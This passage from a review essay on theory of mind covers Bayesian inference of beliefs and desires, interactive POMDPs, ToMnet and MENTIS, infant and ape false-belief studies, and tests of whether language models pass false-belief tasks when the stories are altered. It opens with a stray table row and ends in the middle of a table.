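| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
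| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

As expected, the model that didn't allow for false beliefs was useless for predicting what people thought the student believed. It was also worse at predicting what they thought he wanted. A model can infer from the student's detour that he likes Mexican food only if it allows that he might expect a truck that isn't there.

The motion-cue model is more of a problem for the theory, because it predicted belief judgements about as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, so it missed the finer differences in people's answers. It also had ten weights fitted to the participants' own ratings. In the second experiment, the cue model had 48 such weights and still did much worse than the full model, which is better evidence for mental-state reasoning than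 the first experiment's belief ratings alone.

The researchers left out five scenarios in which the student's path didn't fit the assumption that he was rational, so we can learn little from the results about how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense. The correlations also measure agreement with human observers rather than accuracy, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no real beliefs to check the answers against.

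### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

In the cupboard example, three of the four combinations give the flatmate the same 0.9 chance of going to A, so seeing her go there can't help us choose between them. Their prior probabilities were 0.27, 0.03 and 0.07, and their posterior probabilities are in the same ratio.

More observations of the same kind don't help either. Suppose she repeatedly sets off for A with the same belief and desire, and we never see her open it. We can eventually rule out an accident, but the probability that she thinks the biscuits are in A levels off at 0.81, and the probability that she wants tea levels off at 0.27. Both numbers come entirely from our priors.

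*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies this ambiguity in people who may also be bad at sticking to their plans. In one example, someone takes a longer route than necessary to a vegetarian café. She might be avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knows she would give in, heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed, or just wandering. The model can infer that she strongly likes noodles only if it also infers that she believed the noodle shop was open, because otherwise her route would be no evidence of whether she likes them.

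Assumptions about how people plan can reverse the inferred preference. In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Under a model that treats every departure from the best choice as random error, her choices imply that she prefers doughnuts. The model in Evans and colleagues allows for temptation by giving extra weight to rewards that are close at hand. It gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café.

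Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner has to account for all her biases and limitations, including her false beliefs. If π is a complete description of what she does in every situation, the task is to find p and R such that:

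p(R) = π

The trouble is that for any R at all, some planner gives π. Even an observer who could predict her perfectly would have all of these explanations to choose from:

- She values doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the greatest immediate reward.
- She values *not* doing what she does, and always takes the action with the least immediate reward.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function.

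Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these absurd pairs by choosing the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. For any pair that fits, we can compute π by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π. But each of the absurd pairs takes only a few extra instructions to build from π, so they are about as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account to be longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Reversing the signs in a sensible account also gives one of about the same length in which she wants the opposite of everything.

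This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. It also doesn't imply that we can never know what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that we share assumptions we didn't get from behaviour alone. In the cupboard example, those assumptions are the priors and the rule that she usually goes where she expects to find what she wants.

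Given some assumptions of this sort, more varied evidence can reveal much more about what an agent believes and wants. If the flatmate opens A, ignores the tea and tries B, she probably wanted biscuits. We could also let her see us move the tea to a third cupboard, C, before she opens any of them. If she then goes to A, that suggests she thinks the biscuits are there. Going to B suggests she knows where they are, and going to C suggests she wants tea.

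The flatmate's facial expression may also help. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, showed people emotional reactions to an outcome and varied whether the agent had wanted, expected or caused it. Participants could tell what the agent wanted in all conditions. We can also ask the flatmate, but then we have to assume that she answers honestly and knows what she thinks.

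The inference is harder when the person is still learning, because her early choices may reflect inexperience rather than what she wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone improve at a task and tries to infer her goal. They prove that some methods have guarantees under particular assumptions about how she learns, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases. The same confusion between what people want and what they believe affects AI systems trained on evaluators' feedback.

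### When the other agent is also modelling you

Unlike the student in the food-truck task, the flatmate might be thinking about who is watching her. If she knows where the biscuits are and wants to keep them for herself, she may walk to A to mislead us. To notice this, we need a model of what she believes about our beliefs.

Baker and his co-authors describe the student with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical description of an agent who can't see the whole state of the world and has to plan using probabilities. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended POMDPs to agents who model one another. In an interactive POMDP, an agent has beliefs about the physical world and about other agents' abilities, preferences, beliefs and likely actions. Those agents' beliefs may in turn be about the first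 agent. The food-truck model is the simplest case, in which an observer models someone who doesn't model anyone else.

Nesting beliefs means tracking many possibilities, and many more than the earlier count of yes-or-no opinions suggests, because people can be more or less sure of things. Suppose the biscuits are in A or B, and we record the flatmate's confidence that they are in A to the nearest tenth. That gives 11 possible beliefs. If we don't know where the biscuits are either, we have to assign probabilities to 2 × 11 = 22 combinations of a location and a belief.

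Suppose she is unsure about both the location and what we believe. She has to spread her probabilities over 22 combinations of the two. If we record those probabilities in tenths as well, she could be in any of 44,352,165 states of mind, and we would have to consider each of them for both locations, even though the example involves only one fact and two people.

Practical methods therefore use approximations. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) represent beliefs at each level with a limited number of samples and update those samples. This makes beliefs easier to represent, but doesn't reduce the number of possible plans to compare. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reports that another method's nested belief grows exponentially in size with the number of steps ahead the other agent plans.

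### Learning the model from examples

In all of these systems, the designers write down how agents perceive, reason and choose. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried in an early experiment to have a neural network learn this for itself by watching other artificial agents. They called it ToMnet. It had three parts, which they trained together:

- The character net took in the agent's behaviour in past episodes and summarised what kind of agent it was.
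- The mental state net took in what the agent had done so far in the current episode, along with the character summary, and produced a summary of its present state of mind.
- The prediction net used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next.

The two summaries were just lists of numbers. Nobody told the network what they should mean.

In the false-belief experiment, agents moved around a grid of 11 by 11 squares and could see only the 5 by 5 area around them. Each agent had learned to visit a star first and then go to its favourite coloured object. When it reached the star, the objects had a one in ten chance of instantly swapping places. ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, so it included swaps that the agent had missed.

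The researchers then staged a version of the Sally-Anne task. An agent that preferred blue saw the blue object and had to walk away from it to reach the star. If the star was close enough for the agent to see the objects swap, the agent became much less likely to turn back. If the star was too far away, the swap didn't affect the agent's next move. ToMnet hadn't been trained on these agents, but given a few of their past episodes, it predicted the same pattern.

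ToMnet's predictions weren't exact. It predicted that distant swaps would sometimes affect the agents, which couldn't see beyond a fixed distance. Its predictions showed much the same pattern even when its training included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues see this pattern as an implicit understanding that agents act on their own, sometimes mistaken, picture of the world. But a network could make the same predictions if it had learned only that agents respond to what is near them.

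Predicting an agent's behaviour also doesn't directly show what it believes. In another experiment, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from behaviour. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrower view were more likely to report false beliefs. The researchers doubted that this method would scale, because it needs access to other agents' beliefs during training, and because no system can predict beliefs about every aspect of the world. The reports were an additional output from the same internal state as the agents' actions, and didn't cause those actions.

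### Adding minds to world models

Language models are another way to get a forward model, since they have already learned a lot about people from text. Several recent projects use them to add mental variables to a world model. A review, *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), distinguishes physical world models, which cover properties such as position and material, from mental world models, which cover beliefs (true and false), goals, intentions and emotions. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a system that interprets a person's actions over a series of events, carries its estimate of her mental state from each event to the next, and predicts what she will do in the last one.

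Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, built a system called MENTIS and reported detailed tests. MENTIS is a sequence of instructions to an existing language model and needs no extra training. Given a story and six things that a character might do next, it works like this:

1. It writes down the physical situation and everyone's mental states, including their beliefs, goals, emotions and relationships.
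2. It works out what the character can see, hear, know and infer, leaving out facts she has no access to.
3. It separates each possible action into a physical part (moving a newspaper) and a mental part (hiding a folder).
4. It predicts how each action would change both the physical situation and people's mental states.
5. It scores each action for whether the character would choose it, whether it is physically plausible and whether it is socially appropriate.
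6. It picks the action with the highest score.

The second step is similar to the perceptual-access rule in the Sally-Anne table. The rest differs from inverse planning because the language model writes down one reading of the characters' minds from the story and predicts forward from it, whereas a Bayesian observer would calculate probabilities for all the competing combinations of belief and desire.

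Fei and Zhao tested MENTIS with eight language models on 448 stories of their own, most of them text and the rest images or video. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seeing only the six options, with no story | 31.3 |
| Answering directly | 63.3 |
| Reasoning step by step first | 74.6 |
| Taking the majority of six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| Writing down the physical and mental state first | 82.6 |
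| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 |
| People | 98.5 |

Fei and Zhao conclude that modelling mental states explicitly is necessary for predicting human decisions. Their results do show that it helped, since all eight models did best with full MENTIS. For the one model they analysed by type of story, the gain over answering directly was largest for stories about relationships between people.

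But "necessary" is too strong, because without mental states MENTIS still did slightly better than step-by-step reasoning, and removing the physical states lowered its score more. The mental states also include emotions, goals and social norms, so we can't tell from the 12-point drop how much the beliefs contributed. The majority vote uses only six answers, while MENTIS simulates the physical and mental consequences of all six options, so MENTIS may have had an unfair advantage in computing.

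To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also replaced individual steps with correct answers written by people. They tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.7 with full MENTIS. Giving it the correct account of what the character could perceive and infer added 1.7 points, the correct initial state added 2.8, and the correct consequences of each action added 3.5, the most of any single step. On these stories, the system lost more points by mispredicting how an action would change the situation and the people in it than by misjudging what a character knew.

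## Can behaviour be predicted without representing beliefs?

An observer can predict that Sally will go to the basket without thinking about her beliefs. The observer only needs to have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. Psychologists call this a behaviour rule because it links something observable (Sally put the marble in the basket) directly to an action (she reaches into the basket).

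### Rules about behaviour

In 2003, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected to experiments meant to show that chimpanzees understand what others have seen. To work out what another animal has seen, a chimpanzee has to start from something observable, such as which way the other's head was pointing. But it could predict the other's behaviour directly from that, so adding that it thinks "he saw the food" explains nothing more. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman made a similar argument about infants in 2005.

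Other rules would work too, such as "people who missed the move go to the wrong place." This rule also predicts that Sally will go to the basket, because with two containers there is only one wrong place. Experimenters can exclude it by adding a third container that stays empty throughout. The rule then predicts that Sally is as likely to go to the empty container as to the basket.

Cecilia Heyes argued in 2014 that some results may not require even a rule about how people behave. She uses "submentalising" for general processes, such as attention and memory, that produce the same behaviour as thinking about minds would. For instance, an infant might look longer at a scene because its colours and movements form a combination the infant hasn't seen before.

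The usual reply, which Bennett anticipated in 1978, is that an observer who represents beliefs has much less to learn. Suppose Sally could find out where the marble is in six ways, such as seeing it or being told, and might do five things as a result, such as reaching for it or guarding the container. An observer who connects each way of finding out directly to each action has to learn 6 × 5 = 30 links. One who connects them through a single variable, what Sally believes, has to learn only 6 + 5 = 11. If Sally gains a seventh way of finding out, the first observer has to learn five more links, while the second learns one and can immediately predict all five actions.

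The Sally-Anne task involves only one way of finding out where the object is and one action, so the rule that people look for things where they last saw them is a simpler explanation than a belief variable. The belief variable becomes simpler only when an observer can deal with many cues and actions. Beliefs can also vary in content. *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* (2021) tested 160 children aged three to five on false beliefs about where an object was and about how someone felt. The two abilities developed in parallel, although a rule about where people last saw things doesn't cover feelings. This is only weak evidence for a single underlying ability, because better self-control would help with both tasks.

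To separate the two explanations properly, an experimenter needs a cue that the subject has never seen anyone respond to. Heyes proposed such a test in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk adopted a version of it. The subject tries on a red visor, which she can see through, and a blue one, which she can't, although nobody could tell this from the outside. She then watches other people wearing them. She has never seen how people behave in a blue visor, so she has no rule about it. But if she understands that it stops them from seeing, she can work out what they will miss and what they will do.

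In 2011, Senju and colleagues tested 18-month-olds using blindfolds. Some infants played with an opaque blindfold and others with a trick one that they could see through. All the infants then watched a puppet take away an object that a blindfolded actor wanted. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards the place where the actor would wrongly expect to find it.

A sceptic can still say that each infant learned what she could do in the blindfold and assumed that other people could do the same. But this is a much richer ability than a rule about where people last saw things, and it is close to what some philosophers think understanding other minds is. A more practical worry is that the experiment measures where infants look, and such results have proved hard to repeat.

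### What infants expect

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) started this line of research with 56 infants aged 15 months. An actor hid a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes, and the toy sometimes moved to the other box, with or without her seeing. She then reached into one of the boxes. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes how these infants looked longer when she reached into the box the toy had moved to in her absence than when she reached into the box where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, nearly three years before children can say where Sally will look.

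*Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. A character wanted one of two toys, each in its own box. The toys changed places while he was away, and two other characters either saw the switch or missed it. When he came back, one of them opened the box that held the toy he wanted, and the other opened the other box. The toddlers judged these two characters by what the characters believed was in the boxes, and not just by which toy turned up, which is harder to explain by a rule about searching.

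Another method records where children look before the actor moves. In the best-known study, by Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), a puppet took a ball away while an actor was facing the other way. When she turned back, 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first at the window she would reach through if she still thought the ball was where she had last seen it.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original authors, repeated the study with 160 children and the original films in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They found no evidence that the children anticipated what the actor would do. Only about half looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider her beliefs, so their failure on trials that required this is little evidence that two-year-olds don't understand false beliefs.

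The same problem turned up elsewhere. Kulke and Rakoczy (2018) examined 65 published and unpublished replication studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking, and found that failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes. Several of the partial successes are ambiguous because children anticipated correctly when the agent's belief was true but looked equally at both places when it was false. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues point out in *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults* that children would show the same pattern if they only distinguished people who know from people who don't.

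Schuwerk and colleagues belong to ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of laboratories that includes researchers who reported the original findings and others who failed to replicate them. They decided to test this simpler distinction before false beliefs. In their animation, one animal chases another, which escapes through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The chased animal hides in one box, then moves to the other. The chaser either sees all of this or leaves before the other animal comes out of the tunnel and returns once the other animal is in the second box. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and the researchers record which exit people watch.

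The collaboration released its results in a 2025 preprint, with data from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The full report, which Zimmer includes in her doctoral thesis, gives statistical estimates that imply roughly these averages for the first test trial:

| Share of looking time at the exit by the fugitive's box | Chaser knows where it is | Chaser doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
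| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults did what the researchers had predicted, and the data were over a thousand times more probable if the chaser's knowledge affected their looking than if it didn't. The toddlers expected the knowledgeable chaser to go to the right place, but expected this even more of the ignorant one. On this measure, the data were about 21 times more probable if the chaser's knowledge made a difference, so the toddlers' result is hard to dismiss as noise. On the other main measure, which exit toddlers looked at first, the evidence for any difference was weak.

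Nobody has a good explanation for the toddlers' results. Zimmer suggests that they may not yet distinguish knowledge from ignorance in this setting, or that the films confused them. The ignorant chaser was also away longer than the knowledgeable one, because the designers wanted to keep the action flowing. Toddlers passed simpler tests of the same distinction in earlier research, so a problem with the films seems plausible.

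Even the adults' results are not evidence that they represented false beliefs. The ignorant chaser never saw the fugitive enter either box, so it had no reason to think the fugitive was in the first one. If the adults looked more at the wrong exit, they may have been following the rule that ignorant people make mistakes. The collaboration designed the films so that it could later add a false-belief version, in which the chaser sees the fugitive enter the first box but doesn't see it move to the second.

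Schuwerk and Rakoczy conclude in their review, *Social Interaction in Infancy*, that it is now unclear when children begin to represent how others see or misrepresent the world. Larger studies alone may not settle this. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report that some findings about infants replicate and others don't, and that larger samples can't fix every limitation of the methods.

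### What apes expect

Great apes had shown no reliable sign of understanding false beliefs in tests modelled on the children's versions. Krupenye and colleagues (2016) instead recorded where apes looked. In their first experiment, the apes watched films in which a person in a King Kong suit hid in one of two haystacks, then left the scene while the man pursuing him was away. When the man came back to search, King Kong was in neither haystack, so apes that looked towards the one where the man had last seen him weren't simply looking at his real location.

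*Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* reports that 30 of 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect King Kong to be. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. In the second experiment, which used an object and two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the man would wrongly expect the object to be, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

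The method comes from infant research (Bugnyar, 2017, *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*), so doubts about the infant studies apply here too. Two later experiments tested other explanations. Heyes suggested that submentalising could account for the results, but when Krupenye and colleagues replaced the people with inanimate objects, the apes no longer showed the pattern. Kano and colleagues (2019) then ran a version of the visor test. Some apes had experience with an opaque barrier and others with one that was see-through up close, but the two looked the same from a distance. When an actor went behind the barrier while an object moved, only the apes that knew it as opaque looked to where she would wrongly expect the object. An earlier visor test with chimpanzees raised among people had found no such understanding.

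*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* measured what apes did instead of where they looked. If someone struggles to open an empty box, the best way to help depends on what he believes. He may want the box opened, or he may want an object he wrongly thinks is inside. The apes responded differently in the two cases. The evidence for apes doesn't come only from where they look, though a few experiments with small groups are weak evidence by themselves.

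### One system or two?

If the infant results are genuine, we need to explain why the same children fail the Sally-Anne task for years. Defenders of a one-system account, such as Renée Baillargeon, think that infants can already attribute false beliefs and that spoken tests overload them. Apperly and Butterfill (2009) proposed that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. One develops early and works quickly but handles only some kinds of belief. The other develops later and is flexible but slow and demanding.

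Grazzani, Conte and Datteri (2026) explain in *False belief attribution in toddlers* how the fast system might work. It records where someone last encountered an object, a relation that Butterfill and Apperly call registration. Sally registered the marble in the basket, so the system predicts that she will act as if it were there. Registration links a person, an object and a place, but does not include how the object appeared to the person.

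This gives the account a testable prediction, called a signature limit. The fast system should fail whenever the answer depends on how someone thinks of a thing, as in the case of Sarah-Jane, who didn't know that Mrs Thatcher was the prime minister. Butterfill and Apperly designed a test for this in 2013, and Grazzani and colleagues built it using a puppet with a wolf on one side and a granny on the other.

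In the false-belief film, Anna sees the wolf side of a two-sided puppet at the left edge of a screen. While she is out of the room, the puppet goes behind the screen and turns round. When she returns, it comes out on the right, and she sees a granny. The puppet then disappears under the table, and Anna reaches round the left side of the screen to look for the wolf. This makes sense because she thinks there were two puppets. In the true-belief film, the puppet turns round in front of her, so she knows that the wolf and the granny are the same object. She makes the same search after the puppet has gone, which should surprise anyone who follows what she believes. A system that tracks only where she last encountered the puppet would predict the search equally in both films.

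Grazzani and colleagues showed one of the films to each of 50 toddlers aged 20 to 24 months. They compared how often and how long the two groups looked at three areas of the scene, and found no significant difference on any of the 12 measures. The difference closest to significance was in how often the toddlers looked at the area around Anna's hand, which averaged 2.4 times for those who saw the *false*-belief film and 1.9 for the others.

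The result is compatible with the predicted limit but is weak evidence for it, because toddlers who found the films confusing would also look equally at both. Better evidence would come from people who anticipate correctly in a location task but fail in an equally hard identity task. Low and Watts reported this pattern in 2013, even among adults, whose eye movements didn't track a false belief about identity although they could work out the right answer when asked. But their study also relied on anticipatory looking, and Kulke and Rakoczy included replications of it in their survey. Other researchers have reported that infants can track false beliefs about what an object is, though Butterfill and Apperly reply that those studies involve kinds of object rather than the identity of a particular one.

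### A theory of minds, or your own mind reused?

A person who does attribute beliefs still has to work out what someone with those beliefs would do. According to theory-theory, she uses general knowledge about minds, for example that people usually believe what they see. Some theory-theorists, including Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, say that children revise this knowledge as they meet new evidence, much as scientists revise their theories.

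Simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s, holds that an observer can use her own ability to make decisions to predict another person's, without knowing how decisions work. She pretends to have the other person's beliefs and desires, decides what to do without acting on it, and attributes that decision to the other person. Similarly, you can predict which sentences another English speaker will find ungrammatical by reading them and noticing which sound wrong, even if you can't state a single rule of grammar.

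Bayesian models of inverse planning can fit either view, because their forward model could be a store of knowledge about people or the observer's own planning system run on different inputs.

The two theories predict different mistakes. If people use a theory to predict behaviour, they should make mistakes where the theory is wrong. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed to an experiment by Ellen Langer in which people who had chosen their own lottery ticket asked for more than four times as much to sell it as people who had been handed one. Most people don't expect this. If they were simulating the ticket-holders with their own decision-making system, they should have reproduced the bias. But Kühberger and colleagues (1995) had trouble reproducing Langer's effect, and a person using simulation can also make a wrong prediction because she imagines the situation badly.

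If people predict behaviour by simulating others, their own knowledge should bias their predictions, because they have to keep it out of a process that normally uses it. This does seem to happen. People who know something overestimate how far others will think or act as if they knew it too, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

In an experiment by Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), a participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a set of shelves. The participant hid an object, such as a roll of sticky tape, in a paper bag, so she knew the director couldn't know what it was. The director then told her to move "the tape", meaning a cassette they could both see. The participants were adults who would easily have passed the Sally-Anne test, but most of them reached for the bag at least once during the session.

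Other researchers dispute what the director task measures. Santiesteban and colleagues (2015) replaced the director with a camera, and people did about as well. Their errors may therefore come from difficulty ignoring some of the objects rather than from a failure to think about the director's mind. Alternatively, people may treat a camera as showing what someone would see.

Birch and Bloom (2007) looked for the curse of knowledge in a false-belief task for adults. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each of the four containers. When they knew only that the violin was in another container, they gave the blue one 71% on average and the red one 23%. When they knew it was in the red one,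 they gave the blue one 59% and the red one 34%. Vicki doesn't know about the move in either case, so the participants' knowledge of where the violin was should not have affected their estimates.

The effect appeared only when participants could see a reason for Vicki to look where they knew the violin was. She might plausibly go to the red container because it is in the old place, but knowing that the violin was in a less plausible container didn't change people's estimates. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the study in seven experiments with large samples and found an effect in the same direction, but estimated it to be less than half the original size.

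Leakage also isn't unique to simulation. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) describes an account, close to Leslie's, in which a selection process attributes the observer's own belief by default and has to suppress that belief before it can select a false one. This account predicts the same errors without any simulation. So the curse of knowledge shows that people have trouble keeping their own beliefs out of their predictions, but not which kind of process they use to make those predictions.

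### Three criteria for any system

These debates produced three tests that distinguish a belief model from the simpler alternatives, and researchers can apply all three to animals, children or machines.

A system that represents beliefs should apply what it knows about them to new cues. If it learns that a visor is opaque, it should change its predictions about everything the wearer would otherwise have seen. It should also predict actions it has never observed after that cue. A system with only separate rules would need a new rule for each case.

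If a system predicts behaviour by representing beliefs, its prediction should change when the agent sees the object being moved instead of missing it. The prediction should stay the same when the story changes in ways that don't affect what the agent could find out. Researchers test language models on both points by making small changes to familiar stories. Adding a third container also helps, because there are then two wrong places to look, and the system can't get the right answer just by predicting that an ignorant agent will choose a wrong one.

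If a system represents beliefs, its predictions should depend jointly on belief and desire. Rakoczy (2022) calls this the prototypical form of theory of mind, "belief–desire psychology". Suppose that in a set of stories, Sally is equally likely to think that the marble is in the basket or in the box, and equally likely to want it or to want to avoid it. She will go to the basket if she thinks the marble is there and wants it, but also if she thinks it is in the box and wants to avoid it. A system that uses only her belief or only her desire will therefore be right half the time, and it has to combine them to do better. Researchers can check whether a language model's predictions follow in this way from the beliefs and desires it attributes.

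A system that fails this last test may still have a belief model. Leslie and Polizzi (1998) told children about a girl who wanted to avoid the box with a sick kitten in it but didn't know the kitten had moved. Most four-year-olds who could pass the standard false-belief task got this one wrong.

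## Do language models pass false-belief tests, and do the passes survive changes to the story?

The best language models have passed the classic false-belief tests since 2023. But the stories in these tests, with characters like Sally, Anne and Max, appear all over the internet, so a model could have learned how they usually end without learning anything about beliefs. Researchers have tried to rule this out mainly by changing the stories.

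### The first passes and the first failures

The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the dispute in 2023. A research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief stories, some about mislabelled containers and some about objects that move. Kosinski compared eleven models' results with those of children in past studies. In the final version of his paper, published in PNAS in 2024, GPT-4 solved about as many of the stories as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 directly with people in 2024. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, according to a review by Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*.

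By then, Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to Kosinski's stories could turn these passes into failures. The changes, described in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), shouldn't trouble anyone who understands beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), by Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, recounts one of the original stories, about a container of ice cream labeled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted with her find. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

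The answer is jam, because Anna is pleased about what she thinks is inside. If the container is transparent, she can see the ice cream, so the answer changes. Neither version reveals much by itself, but the two answers together do:

| Ordinary container | Transparent container | What would explain both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | Ice cream | The model works out what Anna can see |
| Jam | Jam | The model follows the label, or the usual ending of such stories |
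| Ice cream | Ice cream | The model goes by what is really in the container |

Ullman found the second pattern: GPT-3.5 gave the label a 95% probability in the transparent version. When Natalie Shapira and colleagues tried the same change on more of Kosinski's stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the models were biased towards the label.

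### Which step did the models miss?

A model could fail the transparent version without having trouble with beliefs. It might not know what "transparent" means, or might not infer that someone who reads a label also sees the container. Pi and colleagues tested these possibilities on March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by adding one hint at a time to the story.

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct | GPT-3.5 correct |
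|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 22% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% | 19% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% | 37% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% | 54% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label reads | 27% | not tested |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% | not tested |

The last two rows are controls. They show that GPT-4 was helped mainly by being told that Anna recognised the ice cream, not by an extra sentence or just any mention of her mind. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models often fail because they miss the everyday inference that people who look at a transparent container recognise what is in it.

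That conclusion is generous to GPT-4, because the hint that worked gives away much of the answer. GPT-4 could infer Anna's tastes from her belief, but it couldn't infer her belief from what was in front of her. Tracking what someone can perceive is part of modelling their beliefs, so the failure Pi and colleagues located still looks like a failure of theory of mind.

### Shortcuts, and the controls for them

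Three studies from 2026 use a more careful set of stories that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back, and the story breaks off after "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he leaves.

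The test uses twelve such stories. Each has 16 versions, which differ in whether David sees the move, how the last sentence is worded, which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, for a total of 192 passages. Whichever word the model gives the higher probability of coming next, "garage" or "fridge", counts as its answer.

A model could get some of these right in several ways that don't involve David's belief:

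| Shortcut | What the model would do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the test | Repeat a published answer | Write new stories, and search the training data for them |
| Familiar type of story | Name the place where David left the wine | Change the story so that he knows about the move |
| Copying | Repeat "the wine in the garage" from the sentence about David | Use true-belief stories that contain the same sentence |
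| Recency | Name the place mentioned last | Vary the order |
| Default to the true location | Name the fridge | Use false-belief stories |
| Question wording | Treat "thinks" as a hint that David is wrong | Compare "thinks" with "goes to get" |

A model can still take a shortcut when the passages are balanced, but it gains nothing by doing so. A model that always names the fridge gets every true-belief passage right and every false-belief passage wrong, so it scores 50%. A model that always names the garage, or whichever place came last, also scores 50%. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a study of what happens inside models, also uses stories in which relying on recency, copying or familiar templates fails.

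Memorization is harder to exclude, because few companies publish their training data. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) checked the public training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and found none of the twelve stories in it. The data will still contain many similar stories.

### How far word patterns go

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the 192 passages to 41 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) released between 2023 and early 2025. In 14 of them, the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% a model would get by always giving the same answer. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), scored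 highest, at 74.5%. Accuracy generally rose with model size, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase.

The 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7% of the time, so a model can match them without a perfect score.

Trott and colleagues also examined whether people, too, might answer from word patterns. A language model's probabilities provide an estimate of what someone could learn from text alone. If word patterns fully explained people's answers, knowing whether David saw the move would not improve predictions based on the model's probabilities. It improved them for all 41 models. The best model's probabilities accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another.

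This is evidence that people use something these models haven't extracted from text. Text may still contain it, since larger models came closer to the human answers and the study left out the strongest commercial systems.

### The trouble with "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models, including OLMo 3 from late 2025, on the same passages and found that the wording of the last sentence mattered a great deal. The models did better on false-belief passages and worse on true-belief ones when that sentence used "David thinks" instead of "David goes to get". Larger models did better on false beliefs but somewhat worse on true ones.

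The table converts their accuracy figures into how often each OLMo 2 model named the old location at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that tracked David's belief perfectly would name that location in 100% of the passages where he missed the move and 0% of those where he watched it, a difference of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Last sentence | Old location, David missed the move | Old location, David watched | Difference in points |
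|---|---|---|---|---|
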